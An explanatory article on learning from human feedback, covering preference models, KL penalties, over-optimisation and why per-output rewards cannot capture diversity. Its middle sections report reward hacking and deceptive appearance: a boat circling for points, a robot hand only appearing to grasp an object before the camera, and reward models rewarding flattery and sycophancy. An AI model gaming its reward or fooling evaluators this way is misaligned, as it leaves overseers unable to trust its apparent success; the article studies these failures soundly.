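# Learning diversity, novelty and other criteria from human feedback

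## How human comparisons replace a hand-written reward

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods that use people's judgements of a system's behaviour instead of a formula for good behaviour. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two outputs and say which is better, a model learns to predict their answers, and the system then trains to produce outputs that the model rates highly. RLHF is now a normal stage in building language models. People could also judge which output is safer, fairer or more interesting, whether a batch of outputs is varied, or whether an idea is new. Because of how the method works, only some of these judgements fit it without changes.

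Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system, called a *policy*, assigns a probability to each possible output, such as a robot's movement, a move in a video game or a written answer. A *reward function* gives each output a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. People have to write the reward function, but what they can easily write down is often only a proxy for what they want.

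OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing. The trained boat instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats, and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the course. The points were meant to mark progress, but rewards for intermediate steps can change which strategy is best (DeepMind, 2020).

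Even a carefully written reward can work less well than human comparisons. For OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers spent two hours writing a reward to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. The reward multiplied backward rotation by a bonus that gave height a weight of 0.3 and two other terms weights of 0.1 and 0.05. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than one trained on less than an hour of a person's choices between video clips. Almost no one can say how much height should count relative to rotation, but choosing between clips only requires telling a good backflip from a bad one, which almost anyone can do. Learning by imitation was not an option, because no one can demonstrate the movement in a one-legged body.

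### Fitting scores to choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Others had learned rewards from human rankings before, mostly on much simpler problems. The 2017 work reduced the amount of human feedback required enough to make the idea practical for neural networks that need thousands of hours of practice.

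After the policy has acted for a while, the software picks two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person says which is better, calls a tie, or declines to compare them. People took three to five seconds on average to answer. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently.

Next, a *preference model*, here a neural network, learns to give clips scores that agree with the choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

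$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ is the score of $A$, and the left-hand side is the predicted chance that a person prefers $A$ to $B$. For a video clip, $r(A)$ is the sum of the predicted rewards at each step; for text, the model usually scores the whole answer once. If the two scores are equal, the chance is one half, and as $r(A)$ rises above $r(B)$, the chance approaches one along an S-shaped logistic curve. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings used to predict who wins.

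Fitting the model means finding scores under which the answers people gave were probable. The cross-entropy loss measures the misfit for one pair:

$$L = -\left[\mu \log P(A \succ B) + (1 - \mu) \log P(B \succ A)\right]$$

The label $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose $A$, 0 if they chose $B$, and one half for a tie. Suppose the model currently scores $A$ at 1.2 and $B$ at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person picks $A$ is 0.69. If the person picks $A$, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the person picks $B$, the loss is $-\log 0.31$, or 1.17, and training lowers $A$'s score and raises $B$'s, with a push more than twice as strong. Because one network produces all the scores, many such adjustments also enable it to score clips that nobody has judged. To guard against careless answers, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer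 in ten is random, which lowers the 0.69 to 0.67 and keeps every prediction from exceeding 0.95.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero, and a score by itself cannot show whether an output is good enough.

### Training against the score

A preference model whose score for a single output serves as the reward is a *reward model*. In language-model training the full reward usually has a second term:

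$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference model, usually the policy from before this stage. The second term is called the KL penalty because its log ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If an answer is twenty times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the log ratio is about 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers that answer's reward by about 0.3.

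Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who applied the method to pretrained language models, wanted the penalty partly to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model had learned. It also discourages the policy from putting all its probability on a few answers. And since they asked their labellers only about style, they relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic. The policy that maximises the penalised reward has a simple form:

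$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point, while with a small $\beta$ the scores almost entirely determine how the policy changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the penalty in its basic diagram of RLHF.

The last step is to collect new comparisons from people, because as a policy improves, it starts to do things that the early comparisons didn't cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, attribute such behaviour to the reward model, which can overestimate the reward in situations where it has had no feedback.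 New comparisons let people mark the endless rally down. The importance of this step depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues found that one early batch was enough for style, whereas summarisation seemed to need continued collection. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adjusting the penalty by tuning $\beta$ helped, but less than retraining the reward model as the policy changed.

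### From backflips to language models

The simulated robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. It landed upright and went straight into another backflip. On eight standard robotics tasks, the agent could not see the existing reward and learned from human comparisons instead. With 700 comparisons per task, it performed nearly as well as an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward.

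Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback beat one trained with the same algorithm on the real score, because labellers rewarded any progress towards passing another car and random exploration rarely leads to a pass. In Q*bert the agent never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Across most games human answers did as well as simulated error-free ones or slightly worse. Each human result comes from a single run, so differences between particular games deserve little weight. The evidence is stronger that the method needs little feedback, since people judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did.

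Researchers soon applied the method to language models. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue stories in a requested style, and people preferred the result to the original model's text 86 per cent of the time. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gathered about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones in 61 per cent of comparisons. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had been trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from single tasks to a wide range of instructions. They hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers, which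 they used to train InstructGPT. People preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF has since been a standard part of training language models.

### When the score and the quality part ways

The successes depended on people being able to recognise the property in question, and people can fail to do so without anyone noticing. OpenAI's researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers had to add thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth. The summariser that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers still preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time, possibly because checking for copying is a quick way to check for accuracy.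 In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), simple surface cues predicted which plans people preferred for mathematics and trivia questions, but were almost no use for predicting which plans helped them.

The property also has to belong to a single output, because the Bradley-Terry model scores each item separately. It can score how polite an answer is, but not how varied a set of ten answers is. People can judge difference, for example by saying which of two items is more similar to a third, but those judgments describe a relation between items.

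Finally, the reward model has to keep predicting well on whatever outputs training makes common. This is the hardest condition to secure, because training changes the outputs. If it fails, the result is *over-optimisation*, in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A system has three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because some irrelevant feature inflates the third score. The model looks sound on ordinary outputs because it gives the better of the two common ones the higher score. Under the formula for the best penalised policy, $\beta = 0.1$ raises the average score from 0.55 to 0.59 and average quality from 0.74 to 0.82. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.005$,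 the average score reaches 0.63 but average quality drops to 0.55, because most of the probability has moved to the rare third output.

Stiennon and colleagues measured the same curve with human labellers. They trained a range of summarisers against one reward model, varying the KL penalty, and asked the labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation the labellers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. Given a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics, one over-optimised policy wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and it used much the same phrasing for a post about a broken fridge.

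Human labels are too expensive for measuring reward model overoptimization in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of humans. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. When they picked the highest-scoring of $n$ samples, true quality followed $d(a - bd)$ for constants $a$ and $b$, which rises to a peak at $d = a/2b$ and then falls. Under reinforcement learning, it followed $d(a - b \log d)$. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, and quality at any given $d$ was no better with the penalty than without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

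More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Over the range they tested, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, that quantity rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. The safe amount of optimisation therefore depends on the amount of data, and their analysis would let the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their judge was also a model. Retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation as well, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports gains that shrink from round to round.

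A decline is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks every output correctly. Gao and colleagues show that well-behaved random noise reduces the gains without reversing them. The damage comes from errors that favour particular features, especially ones a policy can easily produce more of. In a legal reasoning case reported in *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 early in training while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33. By the end of training, the answers had become longer, with more citations and more legalese.

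Reward models can favour features that people don't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add padding, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, keeping the rest as constant as they could. Preference models chose the altered version more than 60 per cent of the time and disagreed with the human majority in about 39 per cent of cases. The added features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. These figures are rough, since people judged only 100 pairs per feature, but the small sample is unlikely to explain the opposite signs. The training data was partly responsible. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators had picked the one with the list 65.5 per cent of the time.

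Developers have known about length bias for years, and their corrections have had side effects. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them near the state of the art. Some of the newer ones penalise long answers so heavily that a short wrong answer can outscore a long correct one. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it expressed no doubt. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model otherwise got right, the model favoured that answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Fein and colleagues could reduce the length and confidence biases by removing a single direction from a model's internal representation, but using the same method to reduce agreement with users also removed agreement that was warranted. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for one feature tends to shift optimisation pressure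 onto others that correlate with it.

A comparison records which answer won, but not why. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model judged answers under a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to its judgements still rewarded sycophancy. Human raters also have biases, such as *typicality bias*, a tendency to favour familiar text over equally good unusual text.

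A reward model that works estimates *quality*, which is how well a single output serves its purpose. *Diversity* is how much the outputs in a set differ from one another. *Novelty* is how much an output differs from what already exists or from what an observer already knows.

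## Why a score for single outputs cannot express diversity

Judging quality, diversity and novelty requires different information. A person can tell whether a joke is funny from the joke alone, so funniness is a *single-output criterion*, which a reward model's score $r(y)$ can express. Diversity is a *set-level criterion* because its measure, $D(y_1, \dots, y_n)$, depends on the whole batch of jokes. Novelty is a *record-dependent criterion* because its measure, $N(y; M)$, depends on both the joke and a record $M$ of the jokes that already exist or that the listener knows.

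A score for a single output cannot express diversity, because diversity is a property of a set of outputs. Ten copies of a very funny joke can each score highly, but together they have no variety. Diversity is also different from novelty, since ten quite different jokes may all come from an old joke book. Novelty is easier to fit into a reward model because it is a property of a single output, but a joke's novelty score goes out of date once the joke is known.

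Adding up scores for single outputs cannot measure diversity, even when diversity is just the number of different jokes in a batch of two. Two copies of joke A count as 1, two copies of joke B count as 1, and A together with B counts as 2. If the batch total were the sum of the jokes' individual scores, A and B would each have to score one half to get the first two counts right, but then A together with B would total 1 instead of 2. No choice of scores works, because a second copy of a joke adds nothing to the count while a different joke does.

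The Vendi Score refines this count by allowing for degrees of similarity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses it to estimate how many effectively different answers a model gives. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen answers with nothing in common score 16. Adding a copy of one answer to a set of two unrelated answers lowers the score from 2 to 1.89, because that answer now makes up two thirds of the set.

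### Why average reward gives no credit for variety

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, which is the average score weighted by how often the policy $\pi$ produces each output:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$$

This expression is linear in the probabilities. Suppose one policy always tells joke A, another always tells joke B, and both jokes score 1. A policy that tosses a coin between them also scores 1, so it gains nothing from its variety. If B scored only 0.9, the coin-tossing policy would score 0.95, less than the policy that always tells A. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest item, so if there is a best output, always producing it is an optimal policy.

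Better reward models don't remove this problem. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that it remains even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the policy has explored every possible output. When several outputs tie for the highest reward, a policy scores the same whichever of them it produces. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers a checker that marks answers right or wrong. A policy that repeats one right answer gets the maximum reward, as does a policy that spreads its probability over all the right answers.

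A measure that compares two outputs can distinguish these policies. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For exact matches, it is $\sum_y \pi(y)^2$. This is 1 for a policy that always tells A and 1/2 for the coin-tossing policy. Its reciprocal gives an effective number of outputs, here 1 and 2.

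In practice, training may not even stay indifferent between equally good outputs. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simple policy that follows the gradient of expected reward. If $p_i$ is the probability of output $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average, then

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

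Suppose jokes A and B each score 1 and a bad joke scores 0, and the policy tells them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average score is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.2. The push on each joke is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B. A gains probability faster because the policy already tells it more often, and its lead then increases its push further relative to B's. This drift toward A lasts only while some worse outputs remain, because if every output earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero. A KL penalty works against the drift, but the spread it protects comes from the reference model.

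### The spread that a KL penalty keeps

With the penalty, and leaving out the prompt for brevity, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To prove that the exponential formula gives the best policy, write it with a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

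Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. When this replaces $r(y)$ in the objective, the reference terms cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the one best policy. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form to the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to work on control theory in 2005 and 2007, which researchers on language models largely rediscovered.

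Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

If two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Suppose a reference model produces three equally rewarded jokes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The best penalised policy produces them in the same proportions. Korbak and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating, in which the reference model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence.

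So the penalty preserves variety that nobody chose. The first joke has probability 0.5 because of the reference model's training text, and no rater has said that 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is a good mixture. The formula also ignores how the jokes relate to one another, so the result would be the same if the first two were the same joke in slightly different words.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lost diversity is usually what the objective specifies, not a failure of optimisation. The odds of one answer over another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards, so with a KL penalty weight of $\beta = 0.001$, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Even among equally rewarded answers, one that was rare before training stays rare relative to the others, because weakening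 the penalty doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities.

The effect is easiest to see when raters disagree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share $p$ of people prefer A to B, the reward gap is $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. Dividing by $\beta$ and taking the exponential raises the odds to the power $1/\beta$. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of an 80 to 20 split. With $\beta = 0.1$, odds of 4 to 1 become $4^{10}$ to 1, and a policy that initially favoured neither option produces the majority's choice 99.9999 per cent of the time. Even a 55 to 45 split, which might reflect only a slight preference for one synonym, becomes 88 to 12. Developers typically use values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1.

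*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that the penalised optimum gives a non-zero probability to every output that has one under the reference model. It concludes that the policy cannot collapse onto a few outputs, but an answer that appears once in a million samples has disappeared for practical purposes.

Dymetman's analysis of right-or-wrong rewards gives a more substantial reason for optimism, at least in theory. As $\beta$ shrinks, the best policy approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among its right answers unchanged. But a real network may be unable to represent that policy exactly, and the objective then ranks imperfect ones. In an example with five possible answers, three of them right, the ideal probabilities for the right answers are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One imperfect policy stays close to these proportions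 but is right 93 per cent of the time. Another gives a single answer a probability of 0.88 and is right 98 per cent of the time. When $\beta$ is below about 0.06, the concentrated policy has the higher penalised reward.

### Typicality bias

The three jokes kept their proportions because they had equal scores. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that human raters would not score them equally. Psychologists have found that people come to like things they encounter often, and that they judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process. If these tendencies affect raters' comparisons, even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will favour familiar text.

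Zhang and colleagues measure familiarity by the probability that a pretrained model gives to the text, and write the reward as

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well answer $y$ serves prompt $x$, $\alpha$ is the strength of the typicality bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that is the same for all answers to a prompt and so cancels out. Putting this reward into the formula for the best penalised policy produces a second factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$. The two factors combine:

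$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Without the bias, the exponent on the reference model is 1. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2. The three equally good jokes, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then get weights of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which normalize to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The effective number of jokes, calculated from the collision probability, falls from 2.6 to 2.0. With an exponent of 5, the probability of the most likely joke rises to 0.92. With the bias, a weaker KL penalty therefore reduces diversity even among equally good outputs, because $\beta$ is in the denominator of the exponent.

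To test whether $\alpha$ is above zero, Zhang and colleagues needed answers that differed in familiarity but not in merit. They used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness, and took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, the answer with the higher probability under a pretrained model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. *Verbalized Sampling* reports an $\alpha$ of 0.57 with probabilities from one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when the difference in familiarity was one standard deviation above average than when it was one standard deviation below.

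These values of $\alpha$ apply to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't go directly into the exponent. We can still calculate the effect for two answers of equal length. If one has an average log-probability 0.1 higher per token, the bias adds 0.057 to its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, that multiplies its odds by about 1.8, on top of any lead it had in the reference model.

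HelpSteer gives fairly good evidence of a bias, but the size of that bias is uncertain. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may be more predictable, so some of the 0.57 may reflect real quality. Four other preference datasets provide weaker support. Across five pretrained models, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, but that comparison did not hold correctness fixed, and in one dataset GPT-4 made the judgements instead of people.

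### Where models actually lose diversity

If raters' preference for familiar answers were the main cause, most of the loss of diversity should come when training on preferences begins. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of *post-training*, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. The last is reinforcement learning, here mainly on tasks with checkable answers. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the pretrained model's diversity.

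| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The Think version lost most of its diversity before any training on preference pairs, while it was learning to imitate reasoning from just two teacher models. Instruct learned from a broader mix of sources and lost less diversity at that stage and more under DPO. RL-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, kept nearly all of its diversity. These results are evidence against explaining the loss by preference data alone or reinforcement learning alone. They are weaker evidence about human typicality bias, because a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs.

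Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, which are not worth keeping. To exclude them, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent of the drop remained, so correct answers had also become more alike, but on a set of short programming problems only 38 per cent remained.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, also trace the loss of diversity to imitation. They had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and used a language model to label features such as the setting, the genre and the main character's name. Larger pretrained models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models wrote less varied ones. When the researchers fine-tuned models themselves, adding more examples reduced diversity further.

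Skobelev and colleagues found that more fine-tuning data brought diversity closer to the human level. They compared models with people answering the same questions, using collision probability, the chance that two answers to a question match. On opinion surveys, three of four models had collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human value. On programming problems the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some model output was more varied than the human solutions. Fine-tuning on human answers lowered the ratios that were above 1 and raised those below it. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in collision probability is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's.

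The two findings are consistent if imitation gives a model roughly the variety of its examples. Springer and colleagues' examples were narrower than the text used in pretraining, while Skobelev and colleagues' came from a whole population of respondents. Neither result rules out preference training as a cause of lost variety. More comparisons would bring a policy closer to the penalised optimum, which is itself sharper than the human distribution. The evidence does show that fine-tuning need not make a model less varied than people. Typicality bias looks like one cause among several, and its contribution probably varies a good deal between models.

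Developers increasingly use language models instead of people as judges, which could make matters worse. If post-training made a model both write predictably and prefer predictable writing, using it as a judge would reinforce the habit. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, using the model from every training stage as both a writer and a judge of short stories. Post-training did make the writing more predictable: measured by a model from the other family, post-trained stories were 7 to 9 per cent less surprising per token in one family and 24 to 25 per cent less in the other. But the judging barely changed. In judgments of which story was better, no post-trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point.

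Nik Khah and Bahreini used only ten story prompts, so they cannot rule out a growth of about 5 points for the most unequal pairs. Their experiment also concerns what post-training adds to a judge's taste, so it doesn't test the human bias in HelpSteer. The post-trained judges showed a different, larger weakness when asked which story was more *creative*. They no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order, and one of them chose the scrambled version 87 per cent of the time.

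### What entropy bonuses and prompts can restore

Since the penalised objective sharpens preferences so strongly, an obvious remedy is to change the objective. The KL penalty combines two things. It rewards *entropy*, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, and it rewards outputs that the reference model finds likely. Slocum and colleagues give the two parts separate weights, $\eta$ for entropy and $\beta$ for closeness to the reference model. The best policy becomes

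$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\eta}\; e^{r(y)/\eta}$$

Ordinary RLHF is the case where $\eta$ equals $\beta$. With $\eta = 1$ and a reference model that gives both options equal probability, an 80 to 20 split among raters produces an 80 to 20 split in the outputs. Weighting entropy separately also works better than raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities. In Slocum and colleagues' example, a model trained with DPO kept writing about a doctor called Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, one of its stories broke down into fragments of code and non-words. The model with the separate entropy weight varied the names and family relationships and stayed mostly readable.

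Matching the raters' proportions is not always desirable. Raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement was probably error, which a policy that matched the proportions would reproduce. Slocum and colleagues got the best results from a compromise between $\eta = \beta$ and $\eta = 1$. An output's probability also still depends exponentially on its score, only with the score divided by a larger number, which is why GX-Chen and colleagues say that entropy bonuses share the problem of KL penalties.

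*The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) proposes replacing the usual KL penalty with a different measure of distance from the reference model, and reports that a suitable choice preserves diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues are more sceptical, because they find that the strength of the penalty and the size of reward differences matter more than the direction of the KL divergence. Under any such penalty, the reference model still determines what counts as variety.

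Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method from Zhang and colleagues, requires no training. The user asks a model for several responses with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee. A model that has collapsed onto its most probable response will give the same joke every time someone asks for one. When someone asks for a set, the most probable response is a set, which can contain different jokes. In creative writing, measured diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct requests. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes from the method at 3.01 on average, compared with 1.83 for direct requests.

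Most of that gain for jokes seems to come from asking for several at once. A plain request for a list already scored 2.93, although asking for probabilities too made more difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. Verbalized Sampling also restored only about two thirds of the pretrained model's diversity, and in Springer and colleagues' tests, prompts that asked for variety narrowed the gap between pretrained and post-trained models but didn't close it.

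Neither remedy uses human judgement about which differences matter. A prompt leaves that decision to the model, and entropy treats every distinct string as a separate output. A policy that tells one joke in eight equally likely wordings has an entropy of $\log 8$, or about 2.1. A policy that tells three unrelated jokes equally often has an entropy of only $\log 3$, or about 1.1, yet most people would call it more varied. Karouzos and colleagues found that diversity of wording and diversity of meaning also diverged in real models. Between the pretrained model and the post-trained Think version, the stories' diversity of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

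## Learning what people count as different

People can tell which differences matter, but the standard comparison only records which item they think is better. Someone who says that joke A is funnier than joke B hasn't said how alike the two are. To learn diversity from people, researchers instead ask which items are more similar, and they fit a model that produces distances between items rather than a score for each item.

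### Asking which is more similar

As with quality, most researchers ask for relative judgements instead of scores. In a *triplet judgement*, a person sees a reference item and two others, and says which of the two is more similar to the reference. Suppose the reference is a pun about coffee, and the other two are a pun about tea and a knock-knock joke about coffee. A person who picks the tea pun is giving more weight to a joke's form than to its subject, but doesn't need to be able to explain their choice. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses triplet judgements to guide a search for varied solutions.

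In *Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025), people see three items, none of them a reference, and choose which two are the most similar and which two are the most different. Three items form three pairs, so the answer ranks all three distances. This allows six possible answers, compared with two for a triplet judgement. With two items there would be only one distance and nothing to compare it with, and larger sets would take people longer. Other researchers ask which of three items is the odd one out, which identifies the closest pair but doesn't rank the other two.

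### Turning answers into distances

An *embedding* gives each item a list of numbers, which work as coordinates, so that the distance between two points stands for how different the items are. As with reward scores, a neural network usually computes the coordinates, including those of items that nobody has judged. Let $z_1$ be the embedding of the reference, $z_2$ that of the item the person chose as more similar, and $z_3$ that of the other item. With $D$ for distance, the *hinge loss* is

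$$L = \max\left(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\right)$$

The loss is zero once the rejected item is farther from the reference than the chosen one by at least the margin $m$. Until then, training pulls the chosen item closer and pushes the rejected one away.

The Bradley-Terry model also works here, with similarities in place of quality scores. If $s_{12}$ is the similarity of items 1 and 2, the predicted chance that a person finds item 2 closer to the reference than item 3 is

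$$P = \frac{e^{\lambda s_{12}}}{e^{\lambda s_{12}} + e^{\lambda s_{13}}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how sharply the prediction changes with the difference between the similarities, and the loss is $-\log P$. Any similarity measure works, such as negative distance.

Suppose the tea pun starts at a distance of 1.0 from the coffee pun in the embedding, the knock-knock joke starts at a distance of 0.8 from the coffee pun, and a person picks the tea pun. The table uses $m = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 5$. For simplicity, the coffee pun stays where it is, and each adjustment moves the other two jokes by 0.2.

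| | Distance to tea pun | Distance to knock-knock joke | Hinge loss | Predicted chance of the person's answer | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| One adjustment | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
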